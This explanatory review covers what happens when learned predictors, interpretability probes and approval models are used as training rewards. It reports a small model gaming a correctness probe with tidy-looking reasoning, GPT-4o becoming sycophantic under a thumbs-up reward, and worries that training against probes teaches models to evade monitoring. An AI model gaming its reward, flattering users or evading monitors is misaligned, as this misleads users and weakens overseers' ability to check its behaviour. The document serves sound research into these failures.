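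Like the word "morally" in the small Llama model, these marks correlate with the right label in the probe's training data. If their count is roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, far below the probe's 0.982, so most of the probe's accuracy must have come from other information that tracked correctness. However, a cue that contributes little to held-out accuracy can still be the easiest way to raise the score.

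The probe also reads the hidden state before the model writes its answer. The reasoning often contains the equation but doesn't have to, so a policy can get a high score for reasoning that sounds finished and then write any equation. Similarly, the LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input.

We know that the first run's policy ended up with a badly wrong score, but not what raised it. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that this policy learned to ramble, writing many answers in a row, while the second run's policy wrote only one. But anything after the first answer comes too late to affect the probe's score. They also traced the rambling of their earlier models to a software mismatch in the evaluation.

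Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction affects the answers. Before training on the probe, pushing the hidden state along this direction changed accuracy about as much as pushing it along a random one. After the first training run, accuracy was 25.3% with a push along the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random push. They take this as a sign that training had given the direction some control over the answers. The evidence is weak because the test used only 97 partly written outputs, and accuracy without any push was 23.7%, so most of the gap comes from the random push lowering accuracy.

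They suggest fitting the probe to solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, so that style can't predict correctness. They haven't tested whether such a probe would still be accurate or would hold up better as a reward.

### Keeping the exact checker in the reward

The probe did no damage when the reward still included the program's score. In one variant, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the program's. The program gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the reward for a wrong answer can't exceed 0.1 even if the probe rates it as certainly correct. In another variant, they had the policy generate eight answers to each problem, discarded the four with the lowest probe scores, and trained the policy on the program's scores for the other four.

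Both variants started from the same model as the second run and trained for 100 steps. Multiplying gave 61.1% accuracy on the first answer and filtering gave 59.8%, compared with 58.3% for the program's verdict alone. Neither gain is statistically significant when the analysis counts one output per problem. The policy from the second run, which trained on the probe alone, got only 7.3%. That policy could have doubled its accuracy in the same number of steps, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the second run's failure.

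A third variant uses the probe only as a baseline. The reward for each answer is the program's verdict minus the probe's average score for the other answers to the same problem. The baseline doesn't depend on the answer being rewarded, so it can't change which policy is best. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this variant but did not run the comparison.

All three variants need a correct verdict on every answer. For human judgment, a person would have to rate each answer, which a probe is supposed to make unnecessary.

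### Rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a language model states as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. They trained Gemma-3-12B, which is about 24 times the size of the Countdown model.

They first had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, picked out about five million checkable claims. It judged 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and couldn't settle the rest. They used these labels to fit one probe that locates claims in an answer and another that predicts which are false. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94.

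When this probe flags a claim, the policy must write a short passage that keeps, corrects or retracts it. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate the probability that Gemini would rate the passage a success. Each has an AUC of 0.88. Their scores are the main part of the reward.

The probes are nonlinear because they learn how much attention to give each token's hidden state before combining the results in a linear last step. But their features are frozen, since the reward probes read the activations of a fixed copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text.

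The reward had several other parts:

- The original Gemma also acted as a judge. An unreadable or badly formatted passage got −0.2, and a vague one got 0, as did one that didn't do what the policy had chosen to do.
- A passage that passed these checks got the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. For retractions, Prasad and colleagues scaled this down so that it couldn't exceed about 0.65.
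- An adjustable penalty aimed to keep retractions at about 40% of the total, because they are easier to learn than corrections.
- There was also a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02.

The most direct measure of success is how often the policy fixes or properly retracts false claims that the probe flagged. Before training, it fixed 4% of them and retracted 13%, according to Gemini. After 360 steps, it fixed 17% and retracted 36%, averaged over three runs. The success rate tripled, from 17% to 52%.

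Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the policy began to hallucinate more.

### The 10% and the 58%

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for a system that still uses the probes after training. As the policy writes, the probes flag claims for it to correct or retract immediately, and they select each correction or retraction from 32 attempts.

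Training alone reduced hallucinations by 10%, from 17.5 false claims per answer to 15.8. The total number of claims per answer stayed at about 63 or 64, so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims. Inserting the corrections into the answer reduced hallucinations by another 35 percentage points by making the text that followed more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the repaired claims themselves, after subtracting true claims that the policy wrongly corrected or withdrew.

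Much of the larger figure doesn't depend on training with the probe's score. Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections from the untrained Gemma gives 24.9 of the 35 points. When repaired claims are counted, the untrained model with monitoring reaches a reduction of about 31%. Choosing the best of 32 attempts adds only a point or two.

Training also made the policy worse at keeping true claims that were wrongly flagged. The monitoring probe wrongly flags about one true claim per answer. The untrained policy kept roughly a third of these claims, and the trained policy kept almost none. Training had this effect because the reward for keeping a claim was always 0. Even perfectly accurate reward probes would not have fixed this fault in the reward's rules.

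Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and did the evaluation, using the same instructions for both, so the evaluation would miss any mistake the probes learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which makes a gross error less likely, but their numbers measure how well the probe kept predicting Gemini's verdicts.

### Whether the probe stayed accurate

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked after training. They had the trained policy write 32 attempts at each repair and used the reward probes to choose one. The success rate was about 55% whether the probes read the features of the original Gemma or those of the trained policy, so the policy's features hadn't changed in a way that made the probes less useful. Goodfire sees this as evidence that the policy could change its behaviour more easily than its representations.

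The check shows that two sets of features lead to equally good choices. It doesn't show that the probes rank the trained policy's passages as accurately as they ranked the original ones, and the paper's full results give some reason to question whether they do. Picking the best of 32 attempts raised the success rate from 17% to 31% for the untrained Gemma but only from 52% to 55% for the trained policy, although it did turn some of the trained policy's retractions into fixes. The trained policy's attempts may be more alike, which would leave less to choose from, or the probes may have become worse at telling good attempts from bad ones. Measuring the probes' AUC on the trained policy's passages would show which.

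For the untrained Gemma, there was no sign of overoptimization even with 256 attempts. The success rate rose steadily to 34%, compared with 22% when Gemma graded its own attempts in words. This procedure applied less optimization pressure than ordinary best-of-256, because a majority vote among the attempts first decided whether to keep, correct or retract the claim.

### Why the results might differ

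The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so no single comparison can explain the results.

| | Yeung and Ramaswamy | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
| Probe | Linear, reads one state before the answer | Attention-based, reads the whole passage |
| Held-out AUC | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Labelled outputs | About 6,500 | About 628,000 |
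| Features | From the latest checkpoint | From the original model |
| Other parts of the reward | Weak KL penalty | Judges, limits on the score, KL penalty |
| Training steps | 100 | 360 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Measure of true quality | Exact checker | Gemini with web search |

Goodfire emphasizes that the features are frozen. The probes never read the policy's own activations during training, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its activations. But different text can also earn a false score. In Countdown, the tidy phrases were in the text, so a frozen copy of the model would have been affected by them too. Freezing the features might have slowed the collapse, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented it. Yeung and Ramaswamy could easily test this by scoring their final outputs with the features from step 0.

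The judges in the Gemma experiment blocked some easy exploits, such as an apology that names no error. A similar judge would have helped less with Countdown, where the bad outputs were readable, on topic and in the right format.

The task itself seems to matter more. Gemma could earn a high reward by retracting flagged claims, and most flagged claims really were false, so the easiest way to raise the score was also a real improvement. After only 60 steps, Gemma properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the probe flagged, up from 13%. In Countdown, the easiest way to raise the score was to change the style of the reasoning, because getting better at arithmetic is hard for a small model.

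It probably also helped that Gemma's probes read the whole passage they were scoring and were trained on about a hundred times as many examples. The model's size may matter too, but neither group varied it.

Prasad and colleagues trained for more steps with far larger batches, so their success isn't just due to a shorter run. But their learning rate was ten times lower, and on long answers the trained policy's predictions differed from the original's by less than 0.02 nats per token. They say the policy might learn to fool the probe with further optimization. The success rate on flagged claims was 56% at step 300 and 52% at step 360, while fixes rose and retractions fell. These figures show no clear sign of a collapse, but no steady gain at the end either.

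### Probes of toxicity and of robot actions

Toxicity is closer to human judgment than arithmetic is, because toxic text is text that people object to. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted linear probes to detect toxicity in the activations of Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The labels came from an automatic toxicity classifier, not directly from people.

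In their first method, Wehner and Fritz had Gemma write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments and used a probe to select the least and most toxic reply to each. They then used direct preference optimization to make Gemma more likely to produce the less toxic reply relative to the more toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. It fell to 11% when the classifier selected the pairs, but this comparison favors the classifier because it also graded the final replies. After training, the probe still separated toxic from non-toxic replies with an AUC of 0.977.

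This is a good result for the probe, but the optimization was mild. The probe only compared replies that the original model had already written, so training could not reward the policy for new kinds of replies that the probe would misjudge.

The second method trained Gemma on the toxic comments themselves. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's toxicity estimate to the training loss as a penalty and let the gradient pass through the probe into Gemma's features. Training on these comments without the penalty raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, the share still rose to 35%. The penalty may have had so little effect because the text was fixed. Gemma could lower the penalty only by representing the same comments differently, which needn't change what it writes.

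The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 instead of 0.97, while newly fitted probes did about as well as before. All these results come from one run per method and 100 test comments, so each percentage has a standard error of three to five points. The differences between 35% and 38% and between 14% and 11% are not reliable.

Wehner and Fritz also cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who used a penalty based on a probe's predictions to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In studies, training models against lie detectors has produced either honesty or evasion of the detectors, depending on the details of the training.

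In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that the score rose but performance didn't improve. The study used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the network that controls a simulated robot. Some of these features seemed to correlate with success in a small pilot test. The researchers then had the robot choose whichever of several candidate action sequences scored highest on those features. The chosen sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, compared with all four when it acted normally.

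Choosing sequences at random or by random features also gave one success in four. So the high-scoring actions were no worse than random ones, and the features probably carried no useful information about which action to take, which is a different failure from overoptimization. But four trials are too few to tell a useless score from a slightly useful one.

### Sampling and backpropagation

Whether a probe survives may depend on how training uses its score. An essay of March 2026, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"*, argues that reinforcement learning is much safer than sending a gradient through the probe. ("Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.)

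The essay imagines a probe that detects cheating on a task and flags 16 of a model's 32 attempts. If the probe is accurate, very few of the other 16 involve cheating, so rewarding them mostly rewards honest attempts. The essay argues that if 99% of the variation in the score comes from real differences in behaviour and 1% from the probe's mistakes, and both are equally easy to learn, then training will change the behaviour far faster than it will teach the model to exploit the mistakes.

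If training backpropagates through the probe, however, the essay expects the model to keep cheating. Cheating may involve many parts of the network, but the probe reads only one direction in the activations, so the quickest way to lower its score is to shift the activations slightly.

The difference shows up in the gradient. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score when it reads the policy's own features on the text $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The average score then changes with the weights according to

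$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term makes high-scoring text more probable, and the second changes the features so that the same text scores higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, and the second is zero when the features are frozen. In the toxicity experiment with fixed text, the probe's penalty acted only through the second term. Another essay, *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, similarly distinguishes direct from indirect pressure. It cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues showing that standard policy gradient methods put no direct pressure on a model to manipulate its activations.

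Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the collapse in their runs to "gradient access" to the probe. But they describe the reward as a single number for each answer, so apparently no gradient passed through the probe. If so, their runs used only the supposedly safer first term and still failed, even though the probe was accurate at the start.

The assumption that both changes are equally easy to learn fails in Countdown, because the policy could learn tidy reasoning much faster than arithmetic. Correct answers tended to have tidier reasoning, so even rewarding only correct answers would make tidy reasoning more common. An exact checker would still give tidy but wrong answers a low reward, but the probe gave them a high one.

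A second weakness is that the argument describes only the start of training. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good and score 0.9, one in 1,000 is an exploit and scores 1, and the rest are bad and score 0.1. Suppose each training step multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its score. After 57 steps, about 99% of the outputs are good. After 100 steps, only about one in 185 is an exploit, so training would look successful if it stopped there. But almost no bad outputs remain by then, and further training mainly shifts probability from good outputs to exploits, which score slightly higher. Exploits make up about half of the outputs after 620 steps and 98% after 1,000.

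A KL penalty limits this process. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy in this example is the one that training without a penalty reaches after 100 steps. The essay's claim is therefore more plausible for short or well-restrained training than for training without a limit. According to the essay, the argument probably fails against a superintelligent model that is actively trying to subvert the probe.

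Critics also worry that a probe used in training will stop working as a monitor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argues that the model will learn to defeat the tools, and developers will no longer be able to see its reasoning. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that researchers should find out whether such training can be safe, but leaves open whether it would do more good than harm in the most advanced models.

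In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain's reward system must respond to the contents of their beliefs. In his simplified picture, desires are a linear function of beliefs, much like a linear probe of valence. Prediction errors train the beliefs and rewards train only the desires, so the reward never directly changes the features it depends on.

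A language model has no such division, since the same weights hold both what it predicts and what it tends to do. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model comes closest, because it keeps the features that the probe reads fixed. In a comment, the March essay's author ranks four options from worst to best: backpropagation through the probe, reinforcement learning on the policy's own features, the frozen copy, and Byrnes's division.

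Byrnes points out that even in his design, if an output happens to get past the probe, the reward will make it more common. A partial success can also be a first step towards a complete one. Such outputs may not have been rare in Countdown. In the model whose outputs were used to train the probe, one in eight wrong answers already had at least three of the marks of tidy reasoning.

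## What happened when deployed systems optimized predicted approval

Companies have optimized products for predicted approval on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. The public record overrepresents failures because companies mostly explain their reward signals after something has gone wrong, and nobody counts the predictors that caused no trouble. Documented failures can therefore show that ordinary commercial pressure is enough to make a predictor fail, but not how often this happens.

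### Thumbs-up as a reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users never see most of the replies a model writes during training, so the signal presumably came from a second model that predicts their ratings. OpenAI's accounts don't describe this second model or report how well its predictions matched users' ratings.

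The feedback signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the feedback signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on feedback, the frank reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.59. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60.

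The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report results for the same model trained without the feedback signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions.

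The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A reply that received undeserved approval in training could receive it again in the test, just as a translation selected using one metric can score too high on a related metric.

OpenAI watched the model's early use for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that its behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

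An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. If that is right, the predictor may have accurately predicted which replies people would approve of in the moment. The problem would then be the label, and a better predictor of thumbs-up could have made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and block launches over bad model behaviour even when A/B results looked good.

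### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI found that a reward signal had led its models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

"Nerdy", a personality that users could select and that was instructed to use playful language, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

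That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it trains models on text its models have written. It found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option but still used the words more than its predecessor did.

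This reward targeted a style, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people's ratings went into it, so it is further from a probe of approval than the thumbs-up signal. But the fault resembles the loss of variety in images optimized for the LAION predictor. OpenAI notes that a single goblin can be charming, so the problem is the repetition.

No evaluation score fell sharply enough to reveal the habit. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. The increase in mentions still didn't look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to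 Codex, its coding tool.

### Nonsense essays with good marks

Automated essay scorers predict the mark a human grader would give, and by 2012 they seemed to do it well. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* describes a University of Akron study that year, which found little difference between machine and human grades on large batches of essays. Education Week (2014) reports that a demonstration the same year also produced scores that aligned reasonably well with those of human graders.

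Les Perelman, a critic of such systems, helped create the Babel Generator to show the limits of this agreement. The program writes grammatical essays that are full of keywords and make almost no sense. One essay got 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutor that uses the same scoring technology as the second reader for the GMAT, the business-school entrance exam. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reports consistently high scores on every system tested, including e-rater, which the testing company ETS uses to produce one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Exam.

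In a commentary on Perelman's work, NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, says that e-rater gives higher scores to essays that are long and have many paragraphs and long, uncommon words. These features probably go with better writing among people who are trying to make an argument, but a program can produce all of them without making one.

The same commentary considers the defence that Babel essays are written in bad faith. They are, and the earlier agreement figures didn't predict the result because they came from essays written in good faith. However, Perelman was looking for failures, and these tests don't show how many students have tried anything similar in a real exam. A student who did would also have to get past the human grader who gives the other score, and people can easily tell that Babel essays are nonsense (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018).

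Cahill and colleagues at ETS wanted an operational scoring system to detect the essays automatically without flagging students' genuine work. ETS received a patent on the approach in December 2023. The patent (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*) describes a classifier trained on both nonsensical computer-generated essays and good-faith ones. This resembles how Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model with adversarial answers, and it probably has the same limit, because a new generator could produce a kind of nonsense missing from the training data.

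### A video score that rewarded sharpening

Netflix's VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which predicts how viewers would rate a compressed video compared with the original, has a long record of use and a well-documented failure. In laboratory tests, viewers rate clips on a five-step scale from "bad" to "excellent", which Netflix maps onto scores from 0 to 100 (Li 2019, *VMAF*). A small regression model learns to predict the ratings from a few measurements of each frame. VMAF resembles a probe in that only this last step learns from human ratings, but its features come from hand-designed formulas rather than a network's activations.

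Netflix built VMAF to judge damage from compression and from changes in resolution. After it released the code, other developers began to tune their own video software with it, and some found that sharpening a picture or raising its contrast pushed the score up. Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, traces this to two of the features. One of them, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's information reaches the viewer. For a single patch of the picture, it is

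$$\frac{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g^2S}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{S}{\sigma_N^2}\right)},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the original patch, $\sigma_V^2$ is the noise that processing has added, $\sigma_N^2$ is the noise in human vision, and $g$ is the gain, the factor by which processing has scaled the contrast.

Compression usually blurs a picture, so $g$ is below 1. Suppose $S$ is 15 times $\sigma_N^2$ and processing adds no noise. Halving the contrast then gives a value of 0.56, leaving the patch alone gives 1, and multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives 1.28, as if the viewer got more information from the processed patch than from the original. The second feature, which measures lost detail, has a special rule for contrast enhancement that also lets it exceed 1.

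Li's solution was a "no enhancement gain" (NEG) version of VMAF, which caps the gain in both features. The table shows scores for the first frame of a standard test clip, without the usual upper limit of 100. The last two rows use libaom, an open-source AV1 video encoder to which Google had added a setting that optimizes for VMAF.

| Version of the frame | Standard VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
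| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The two versions give different results on whether tuning helped. Li accepts that sharpening and contrast adjustments can make a video look better when used well, but says that VMAF scores them too highly when developers overdo them. NEG is designed to exclude any benefit from these adjustments, because people comparing encoders want to know which one compresses better.

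Li also compared both versions' scores with viewers' ratings of compressed and rescaled videos, and the correlation was the same. Netflix's repair had therefore not made NEG less accurate on these videos. But the original version's weakness could not show up in an ordinary accuracy test like this one, because the test videos had not been enhanced.

The incentive to exploit the weakness was large. Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, cite a study in which processing videos before compression cut the data needed for a given VMAF score by 37.91%, compared with 4.69% for optimizing the compression alone. They searched for the processing settings that raised VMAF most on 618 videos. The best method, a local contrast adjustment, raised the score by a median of 50.2%, and by 218.8% in one case.

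For six of the videos, 114 people chose between pairs of versions. The original won 58.3% of its comparisons, although processing had raised VMAF by 46% on average. Viewers did like one of the methods, a form of tone mapping, so a higher score was sometimes deserved. They least liked a combination of sharpening and brightness correction, which was also the most effective way to raise NEG, by 5.93% on average and by as much as 23.6%. The NEG test may have used different settings from those used for the videos people saw, but it shows that processing could still raise the score despite the cap.

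Searching directly for a high VMAF score does more damage. In *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025), an image optimized until VMAF reached 100 looked noticeably poor. Developers can now follow VMAF's gradient when they train an encoder. In the 2019 talk, Li described this as impossible without a second network to imitate the score. *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (2026) proposes adding other quality metrics to the training objective so that the encoder gains less from exploiting this one.

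### Where VMAF has stayed useful

Netflix has optimized for VMAF for years without reporting a collapse. Li explains in Streaming Media's *How Netflix Leverages VMAF, Part 2* that Netflix's system encodes each shot in several ways and picks the combination with the best average VMAF for a given amount of data. Butts reports in *Netflix Deploys Machine-Learning-Based Protocol to Improve HDR* that, after A/B tests in 2021, Netflix had optimized its whole catalogue of high-dynamic-range video with VMAF by June 2023.

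This is best-of-n selection from a small and familiar set. If the candidates differ only in resolution and compression, as seems likely from the method, none of them has the extra contrast that inflates VMAF scores. An outside developer who wants to win a comparison between encoders can try many more ways to raise the score.

Netflix's viewing figures are weaker evidence of VMAF's accuracy than they appear. *AV1 at Netflix*, from AOMedia, the industry group behind AV1, reports that the format raised VMAF scores by up to 10 points in difficult conditions and increased 4K viewing by 5%. But it attributes the extra viewing to lower bandwidth needs, which would have had this effect whether or not VMAF was accurate.

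Viewer ratings are better evidence. In *Streaming across viewing conditions* (November 2026), both variants of VMAF were among the metrics whose rankings best matched those of viewers, with no significant differences within that group. The videos varied in compression and in how people watched them, so the study supports VMAF for its original purpose but doesn't test it on videos tuned to raise its score.

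Even mild selection exposed one of VMAF's errors. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VMAF v1*, write that the old version had reliably guided Netflix's encoding for years but tended to choose too high a resolution at low bitrates, partly because one feature was not sensitive enough to blocky artifacts. Resolution is one of the main things Netflix uses the score to choose. The new version, released in June 2026, adds a feature that measures these artifacts. According to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, *VMAF v1*, it also turns on the NEG cap by default.
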